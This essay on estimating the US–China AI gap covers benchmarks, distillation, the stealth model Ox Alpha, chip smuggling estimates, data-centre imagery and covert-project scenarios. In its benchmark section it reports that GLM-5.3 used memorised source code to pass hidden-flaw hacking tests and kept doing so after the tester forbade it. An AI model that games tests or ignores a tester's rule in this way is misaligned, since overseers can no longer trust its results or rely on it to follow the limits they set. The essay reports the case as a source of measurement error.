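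For a single level of capability, the formula is plain arithmetic. But using the result as today's lead assumes that both sides progress at the same steady pace and that neither has changed how long it holds models back. The models being compared are several months old, so they won't yet reflect a recent speed-up inside the leading companies or a follower's new access to many more chips.

### What distorts the measured gap

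Developers can train towards well-known tests, deliberately or by letting the questions slip into the training data. A 2026 comparison tried to measure the effect by separating nine benchmarks whose questions are public from eight whose questions are at least partly private. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. They discarded cases in which an untested model had probably crossed the threshold first, which left about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

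Tuning to public tests is the most natural explanation for this large difference, but there are others. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts instead of the Chinese developers' own services, to avoid revealing the questions. Some hosts run the models slightly badly, which would make the gap look too large. Questions from two of the private benchmarks may also have leaked to developers of closed models, since OpenAI had access to part of one and developers could have seen questions from the other during testing. I would still give the private results more weight, and I think a general gap measured on public questions is probably a few months too short.

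A model's memory of open-source code also distorts hacking tests. The company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without analysing the code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model. GLM-5.3 kept using remembered code even after Irregular forbade it. However, Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memory, so some of this error cancels out when GLM-5.3 is compared with them.

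Testers can also underestimate the follower's capabilities. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can let a developer close the gap faster than its own research would allow. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to harvest outputs from American models. The gap might widen if American companies cut off access to those outputs.

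Distillation also makes the follower's progress depend on when the leader releases its models. A Chinese developer can't train on the answers of a model it can't query, so its progress may also slow when an American company delays a release. The measured gap could then stay at four months while the true gap grew by the length of the delay.

A distilled model can surpass the model it was distilled from in a particular field, because its developer can add training of its own. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly trained on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than that model in a set of ten hacking scenarios built on real flaws.

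Outsiders may have to find a Chinese model's dangerous capabilities themselves after its release. In its full assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. CAISI finished testing three weeks after the release and published a summary nine days later. Meanwhile, people relied on first impressions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8 and winning praise from Silicon Valley's elite. CAISI later rated it level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and below Opus 4.8 in cyber capability.

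*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, on two hacking benchmarks and let vetted security partners examine the model before releasing the weights. Z.ai admits in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", so even complete reporting would have given outsiders little warning before the summer.

### DeepSeek R1

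On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had reportedly told US officials that it was four to six months ahead. R1 still came as a shock, partly because of its price. An Epoch AI newsletter that month described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Release dates support OpenAI's figure, since R1 crossed several benchmark thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview did. But a Chinese company seemed to have caught up in less than seven weeks to anyone who compared R1 with the full o1, which had gone on sale in ChatGPT only on 5 December (the version for software developers followed on 17 December). On the ECI, DeepSeek had not quite caught up even by May 2025. The improved R1 it released that month scores 142.2, half a point below the full o1, which was then more than five months old.

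Officials who heard "four to six months" may have thought the lead was safer than it was. Four months was about one generation of models at that winter's pace, and the lead appears to the public to end on the day the follower releases its model. An estimate in months should therefore come with the date by which the follower will probably match a named model. For o1-preview, a lead of four to six months would have put that date between mid-January and mid-March 2025.

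Impressions then swung too far the other way. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since. Later in 2025, CAISI tested R1, its May update and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the DeepSeek and American models did about equally well on questions of science and general knowledge, the kind that had made R1 famous, but that in software engineering and cybersecurity the best American model solved 20 to 80% more tasks than the best from DeepSeek.

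### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, the model Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. OpenRouter listed it as a "stealth model", and nobody claimed to have made it. It was free for about a week, handled text, images and video, and impressed programmers. Five days after it appeared, Euronews published *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026), although no company had yet confirmed that the model was Chinese. Others guessed that Microsoft or Google had made it.

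Developers identified the likely maker of Ox Alpha within two days. They began with the tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into short pieces before processing it. Each model family cuts text differently, and services report the number of pieces. A tester can therefore send the same passages to two models and compare the counts. International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* cites an analysis of 22 August that found a match with Z.ai's GLM family in 30 of 30 cases, and an error code that both used.

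The tokenizer alone couldn't show that Z.ai had made Ox Alpha, because Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models and any company could have built Ox Alpha on one of them and kept the tokenizer. The error messages were better evidence because they came from the system that served the model. Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* describes how one tester sent a deliberately faulty request and received a reply that exposed internal details that pointed to Z.ai.

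Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was its model. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that it was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash and that the company then published the weights. Ox Alpha was thus a relative of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced under its own name six days before Ox Alpha appeared. The alarm of 25 August had little to do with any change in the gap.

Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) also reports that Z.ai said Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test. If true, this is informative because one of the platforms had said that the provider could process up to 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) a day. But Z.ai's statement is about the chips that ran the finished model, and Z.ai may have trained it on different chips.

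Anonymous tests have become common. Politis traces the earlier Pony Alpha to Z.ai, Hunter Alpha to Xiaomi and Owl Alpha to the Chinese technology company Meituan. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* names ByteDance, Alibaba and Singapore's Sea among the companies that launched models in 2026 without at first taking credit. These tests let an analyst examine a foreign model before its official release and calculate a minimum for the release delay, which was six days for Ox Alpha. It is unwise to send such a model anything confidential. According to OpenRouter's page, the provider of Ox Alpha kept users' data, but the other platform that offered the model stated the opposite.

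### If the rival stops releasing its best models

This method works only if the rival keeps releasing its best models, or models close to them. If it stops, the measured gap grows by a month every month, and an outsider looking only at benchmarks would conclude that the rival's country had fallen behind, even if its unreleased models had not.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. They might keep future models from the public altogether or allow them only within China.

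Releases continued after the report. Moonshot put out Kimi K3 nine days later, seemingly without close official scrutiny. Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech at China's main AI conference that month, though he also called for early warning of risks and insisted that AI must remain under human control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. In November, the House committees still described limits only as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

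ChinaTalk's writers imagine what would happen if a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. They call it GLM 6 and describe three outcomes:

- **Open release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours, as before. Beijing accepts the damage from hackers for the sake of worldwide adoption and inspects later models more strictly. The measured gap remains a good guide.
- **A Chinese version of Project Glasswing.** Ministries and large state companies get the model first, then trusted technology companies, and other Chinese firms some months later. Foreigners eventually receive a weakened version. The rival's release delay in the formula grows from weeks to perhaps half a year.
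- **A secret model.** The state keeps the real GLM 6 for itself, including for espionage and defence, and lets Z.ai sell a weakened model under the same name. Outsiders can still compute a measured gap, but the answer is wrong.

The four writers disagree about the odds. Jordan gives restricted release 65%, open release 20% and secrecy 15%. Aqib gives open and restricted release 45% each. Lily gives restricted release 45%, open release 35% and secrecy 20%. Irene thinks secrecy is most likely, at 45%. She points to China's history of hidden strategic projects and argues that a model is easier to conceal than a mine or a factory, especially as nobody has a confident count of China's chips. She thinks the main difficulty would be staff, since the country's top researchers form a small circle and many have worked abroad.

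Jordan, Aqib and Lily all put the chance of open release below one half, so by their estimates this method would probably fail for the first Chinese model of that class. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that they were too pessimistic, because Z.ai released it openly after two weeks even though it scored within two percentage points of Mythos on Anthropic's test. But GLM-5.3 was weaker than the best American models of the time, and Beijing would have more reason to withhold a model that was ahead of them.

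A widening measured gap could therefore mean that the rival has slowed down or that it is hiding its best work, so an analyst should first look at how its releases have changed. A developer may have started hiding work if it stops publishing weights, offers foreigners an older version, stops releasing models after doing so regularly, or releases a new model that is strong in every field except hacking. In any of these cases, the analyst should increase the rival's delay in the formula, by months if the signs are strong. If Chinese public models did not improve for half a year and the analyst attributed all of that to hiding, the measured gap and the rival's delay would each rise by six months, and the estimate of the true gap would not change.

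## Counting chips, power and data centres

A developer that stops releasing its models still needs a data centre to train them. A large training run uses tens of thousands of AI chips, which need a building, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the data centre, even though the finished model fits on a few disks. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a developer has can estimate the largest training run it could have carried out.

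The calculation gives an upper limit on training compute, even if the developer has released nothing. The limit is not by itself an estimate of capability, because the developer may have used far less compute, and two developers with the same chips can end up with very different models.

### Production and sales records

Counting chips starts with the sellers, because there are few of them. Epoch AI tracks the data-centre chips of Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's chips. It estimates that these make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The count leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's.

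The sales figures come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts global AI compute in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e, which need over 10 gigawatts of power. That total quickly went out of date, as the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e.

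The next step is to work out who owns the chips. Around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five large cloud companies, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It uses reported revenues for Chinese customers and data centre capacity for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that the results rely on publicly available industry research and are no substitute for proprietary research. A government that can ask the sellers for their order books should be able to estimate ownership more accurately.

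Owners often rent their chips to others, so ownership doesn't show who can train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the chips that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use, starting from the power capacity they disclose. The totals include chips that serve customers, so they overstate what is available for training. The explorer covers no Chinese developer, and it omits Safe Superintelligence, whose unreleased work is among the hardest to judge. Model documentation seldom fills the gap. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that developers publish little about their hardware.

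China's own production is harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on which input is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* counts wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. It conservatively puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Less than half of that would be enough to make millions of Huawei's Ascend processors.

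Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and gets a much lower figure. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so the lower figure is the better guide for now. It would need revising if China found a large new source of memory.

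A count of chip supply can miss unknown channels. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known way in which China obtains chips, and a companion article estimates the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the second figure were well above the first, there would have to be an unknown source of chips. However, the comparison can't reveal a secret model, because outsiders don't know to include it in the demand estimate.

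Sales records also don't show where the chips are. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, listed about 500 installations from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They compared the list with chip sales and found that it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of early 2025. Coverage was better for the most important systems, with the list including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

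The list's gaps were also uneven. Epoch AI, which hosts the data, estimates that the list included 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. It covered 43% of Meta's capacity and 10% of Amazon's. These percentages describe early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to late 2026, because the world's stock of chips has grown so much since then. Sales figures now give a nearly complete world total, but public knowledge of where the chips are is still patchy, especially in China.

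### Customs records and smuggling

Most AI chips cross a border before anyone uses them. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The China figure understates what Chinese developers can use, because American rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries.

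When one country exports goods to another, both should record the shipment, so a large mismatch between their records deserves attention. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently, so the mismatch doesn't prove smuggling.

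Researchers can also trace individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, used procurement, trade and corporate records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian mismatch. This kind of evidence is firm but covers very little of the trade.

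Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how many advanced AI chips were smuggled into China between October 2022, when the US began restricting their sale there, and the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number at both points.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100e, most of it from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or roughly 141,000 H100e, though in the indictment they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's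 sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

After discounting doubtful cases, Epoch AI scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80% (an endnote gives 60% as the upper end). It based this guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, because the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

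The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. For most of the period, it assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The combined figure blends the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

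| Estimate | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's. The study implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories, so smuggling would account for about 19% to 57% of its total across the range of estimates. An analyst who ignores smuggling could therefore underestimate China's computing power by more than half.

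The combined range is narrower than either of the two estimates it averages, which is a reason for caution. Averaging justifies a narrower range only if the estimates' errors are independent, and these two count some of the same chips and rely partly on the same journalism. Agreement with earlier work is also weaker support than it seems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

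### Satellite images and power supply

Satellite images can show when a data centre starts operating. An image of Huawei's Horinger data centre, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, taken on 18 August 2026, shows Building 5 structurally complete, with coloured smears over some of the fans on its cooling towers. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving objects leave coloured smears. Cooling fans turn when there is heat to remove, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the building as operational. Building 6 was still under construction, and work on another planned building had not begun.

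Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units also indicate how much power the site's chips can use. Epoch AI combines this with company disclosures and the supply of chips to estimate that Horinger has 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and 81,000 H100e of computing power. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

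Estimating a data centre's computing power from its electrical power depends on which chips are inside, and an image can't show that. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus system needed about 300 MW for 200,000 Nvidia chips, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each. Horinger's Ascend chips need about 2.1 kW for the same computing power. The world's stock of chips in January 2026, which included many newer Nvidia chips, needed only about 0.7 kW. An analyst who measured 170 MW correctly but knew nothing about the chips could estimate the site's computing power at anywhere between 81,000 and about 250,000 H100e.

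Electricity supply provides a second way to estimate how many chips a site can run. Substations, power lines and backup generators are visible from above, and utilities have to plan for demand as large as that of Colossus, which drew as much power as 250,000 households. The estimate is an upper limit, because developers often secure electricity before the chips arrive. Neither overhead images nor the power supply shows whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

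Imagery is most useful for large, purpose-built sites that someone has already found. Chips in smaller or shared facilities don't stand out from ordinary computing. Documents can help analysts decide where to look. Strider (2025), a private intelligence company, identified 207 AI data centres belonging to Chinese organisations, 106 of them in operation. But the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of chips, because the largest sites can hold hundreds of times as many chips as the smallest.

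### The largest possible training run

Once an analyst has a number of chips, the limit on training compute follows from one multiplication:

**training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so 35% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days gives about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than at 40%.

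If each chip draws 1.5 kW, as at Colossus, the run needs 150 MW, about as much as 125,000 households use. Outside estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. In 90 days, the hypothetical site could supply enough compute to train GPT-4 about 13 times, or a little over half the compute used to train Grok 4.

The same formula shows how long known sites would need for runs of that size if every chip worked on them.

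| Site | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Time for GPT-4 | Time for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7 days | 165 days |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 8 days | 204 days |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 3 days | 83 days |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1.2 million | 3 × 10^27 | 14 hours | 14 days |

The figures for Horinger are probably too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Utilisation at Horinger may therefore be well below 35%. The H100e is another source of error, because a chip that is fast at 8-bit arithmetic can be mediocre at the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, or the reverse. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while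 the calculation above uses the H100's 16-bit speed.

A national total also can't be used directly in the formula. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in one place, they could perform 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. But sellers told reporters that typical orders were for 200 to 300 chips, and that one was for 2,000. In the same time, a buyer with 300 H100s could perform about 4% of GPT-4's training compute. How much the smuggled chips contribute to China's frontier models depends on how many the leading developers bought, which the study doesn't estimate.

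The calculation can also point to a developer that few people are watching. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that later founded DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them could perform roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or two-fifths of GPT-4's training compute. An analyst who knew of the purchase would have had reason to follow the firm two and a half years before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

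### From compute to capability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, through better network designs, data and training methods. Published estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. The gain looks larger when researchers measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model, because the latecomer benefits from what others have learned in the meantime.

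Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed for an equally good model falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching it in two years would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which still requires a substantial cluster. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, matching it would take less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in two days. A limit on someone's training compute would then be almost no help in judging whether they could match a two-year-old model.

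The gap between the US and China shows how much this matters for a present-day estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* states that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The customs figures above give a ratio of about seven, though they count where chips ended up since 2022 and not who uses them. To turn a ratio into a lead in months, suppose both countries know the same methods and put the same share of their chips into training. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models has grown four to five times a year. Multiplying 4.5 by the gain in efficiency gives the yearly growth in effective compute, and the lead is the time that growth takes to cover the ratio:

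**lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

| US compute advantage | Efficiency gain of 3 times a year | Efficiency gain of 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 9 months | 4 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 months |

Faster progress in methods shortens the lead that a hardware advantage gives, because the follower catches up sooner. The estimated lead can range from four to 13 months, even though the estimate assumes both sides are equally skilled.

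The measured gap doesn't settle which efficiency figure is right. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, an article on a financial news site, attributes to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the finding that a 16-fold advantage would be worth about 13 months, but that distillation recovers roughly half of it. That fits the table if efficiency improves 3 times a year. At 60 times a year, the hardware alone would explain a gap of about six months and distillation need not have contributed much. The two accounts predict different things if American companies manage to stop distillation, since the gap should roughly double on the first and barely change on the second. (They overlap to the extent that gains from distillation are part of the higher efficiency figure.)

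Compute is more useful for ruling out a capability than for estimating one. If a developer's hardware could not have performed even a tenth of the operations used to train the best public models, a claim that the developer has overtaken them needs strong evidence of better methods. A developer with ample hardware may have a frontier model, or may have used the chips to serve customers.

### How much could stay hidden

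A government may worry more about a covert project on chips that nobody has located than about Horinger, which Huawei isn't hiding. The most detailed public model of that risk accompanies AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario that Larsen, Dean and colleagues published in July 2026. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and each has to be confident that the other isn't cheating.

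Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. New chips would go only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check deliveries.

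A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, quotes a second result from the model's documentation, on deliberate cheating. If the US carried out the policies competently and China began an equally competent diversion effort one year before the deal, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% range, so under the model, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

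That sentence sets a demanding standard of evidence. American officials might well know of suspicious records or missing chips long before they had unambiguous proof, so 1.4% shouldn't be read as the amount that could disappear unnoticed. But the result assumes a working agreement and a competent American government, so it doesn't describe what the US can trace today. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A treats as untraceable, and sellers' customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips. These chips will matter less by 2029 if the world's stock keeps growing quickly, because most chips will then be new.

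A covert effort could also become larger than the percentages suggest. In January 2026, 0.1–1.4% of the world's 15 million H100e was 15,000 to 210,000. In 90 days, the low figure could train two models of GPT-4's size, and the high figure slightly more than one Grok 4. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year until early 2029, the same percentages give roughly 230,000 to 3.3 million H100e. The project's own median estimate for a secret Chinese effort is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is more than Colossus 2 has now, though the declared data centres of 2029 would be many times larger.

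Larsen and colleagues argue that a covert project of this size would fall behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive advantage. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox also reports the view that smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. This conclusion depends on the open projects continuing to add hardware, as they do in the scenario, and on the covert project not finding much better methods.

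One reader objected in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a secret team might develop a design closer to the human brain and need far less compute. The reply was that such leaps have been rare at well below frontier levels of compute, and that nothing in the Plan A scenario makes them more likely. That is a fair answer, but past frequency is weaker evidence once AI systems do the research. The scenario's main protection is to limit progress in algorithms while allowing growth in hardware, because only algorithms can leak to a covert project.

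According to the follow-up post, many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". They think further work could improve the analysis significantly. The range of 0.1–1.4% is best read as one careful group's judgement, because it can't be checked against any past case of a state hiding AI chips from an agreement.

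The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has responded to the objection that states would sign an agreement and then cheat. It expects some chips to escape monitoring and admits that nobody knows how many. One of its researchers guesses the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s, enough to train anything from one GPT-4 to nearly three Grok 4s in 90 days. MIRI expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out and investigators find others. It also thinks that leaders who feared extinction would accept intrusive checks and threaten severe penalties. This last argument is the weakest part of the response because it assumes political will that is missing today.

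MIRI emphasises tracking chips over searching for secret sites, mainly because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few factories to declared data centres, where they would check how developers use them. A search for hidden buildings has to cover a whole country, and finding nothing may only mean that the searchers looked in the wrong place. Even if some chips left the factory and never arrived, inspectors would know how many were missing, which would limit what a secret site could contain.

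Chip tracking is weakest for chips sold before it began, because their records are incomplete, and China's domestic production adds to the problem. Falling training costs are a longer-term threat. Astral Codex Ten notes that if academic-grade hardware could one day train a dangerous model, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough and chip tracking would no longer work.

Research can also continue on very little hardware. According to an early analysis that MIRI cites, researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Many of those ideas still need a large training run to confirm that they work, but a state could prepare them without a data centre that anyone would notice. MIRI therefore also wants to monitor AI researchers. It guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would slow to about a third of its current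 rate without the 500 most important researchers.

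## Evidence from people, documents, leaks and incidents

The people who work on a model know whether it is finished and what the developer's staff use it for, which outsiders can't learn by counting chips. These people leave evidence that outsiders can read, such as research papers, job advertisements and purchase orders. Mistakes can reveal even more, as Anthropic's leaked draft announcement of Mythos Preview did. But outsiders see only the evidence that happens to become public, and some of the people who produce it want to impress or mislead.

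### The watchboard

The most detailed public plan for following a country's AI research from open sources is four years old. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a "watchboard" that would search Chinese-language sources and alert analysts to progress towards broadly capable AI. They had built a prototype, and the work went roughly as follows:

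1. List the organisations and people to watch. They started with about 30 organisations, then added speakers at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and scientists whose email addresses confirmed where they worked.
2. Put everything into one database, merging variant names and removing errors. Shared papers and citations then show who works with whom.
3. Write down what progress might look like from outside. Their indicators include new buildings, larger budgets, concentrations of computing power, suspicious purchases, the arrival of foreign-trained specialists and the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research.
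4. Turn the indicators into 100 to 200 search terms in Chinese and English, and run them regularly against the database, a large collection of scholarly papers and the internet.
5. Have analysts who read Chinese check the alerts and adjust the terms.

They thought 11 people could run the service. By CSET's count, China has more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing foreign science and technology from open sources.

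The report describes one success and one failure. The success concerned Xiamen University, which an earlier survey of AGI projects had dropped from its list after a project there ended. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute, 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent, and staff who spoke openly about AGI. The success was modest because the searchers found no major AGI programme and could conclude only that the university was moving back towards one.

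Hannas and his colleagues missed or dismissed several signs of AI activity in Wuhan. A school at Wuhan University published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other organisation in 2015 and ranked second in 2020, but they noticed this only in mid-2021. They had already seen a $10.2 million grant to a brain-mapping project in the city, almost 90 times the average for such grants, but had dismissed it as an outlier, so more data would not have helped in that case. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021.

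Counting papers can also overlook companies. The top 20 organisations in the 2020 ranking were all universities, so a similar ranking would not have identified a company like DeepSeek.

The watchboard apparently never became the permanent service its designers wanted. Officials agreed in principle, but no intelligence agency was suited to run it and nobody wanted to pay for a new organisation. Three of the four designers wrote in *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) that the US and its allies still "lack a reliable system to track China’s AI progress". Their work has continued as separate reports, including one that CSET published in December 2025 on AI in robots and drones.

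The Wuhan report shows what staff moves and job advertisements can add. Two scientists who had returned from American universities, Zhu Songchun and Wu Zhiqiang, led a new institute in the city. Zhu was known for arguing that AI must learn by acting in an environment, so his arrival suggested what the institute would build, and it later developed a simulator of a whole society. Zhu's other institute, in Beijing, was still advertising for staff in early 2021. Hannas and colleagues infer from this that the plans for a general AI platform in Wuhan, announced that May, predate the Beijing institute. An advertisement shows what an employer intends and roughly how far it has got with hiring, but not whether the resulting system works.

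### Procurement records

An army that wants to buy software from outside suppliers has to tell them what it needs. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study from the security company Recorded Future, used these stated requirements to examine how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and China's defence industry were adopting generative AI for intelligence work.

Haver collected procurement records, patents, military newspapers, academic papers and contractors' websites. The Chinese term for "large model" also covers systems that generate nothing, so she counted a record only if something else in it confirmed that the model was generative. She then looked for a stated purpose, and narrowed hundreds of likely references to generative AI to three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work and 15 plausible ones. The 15 were too vague about the model, the data or the use to be classed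 as likely.

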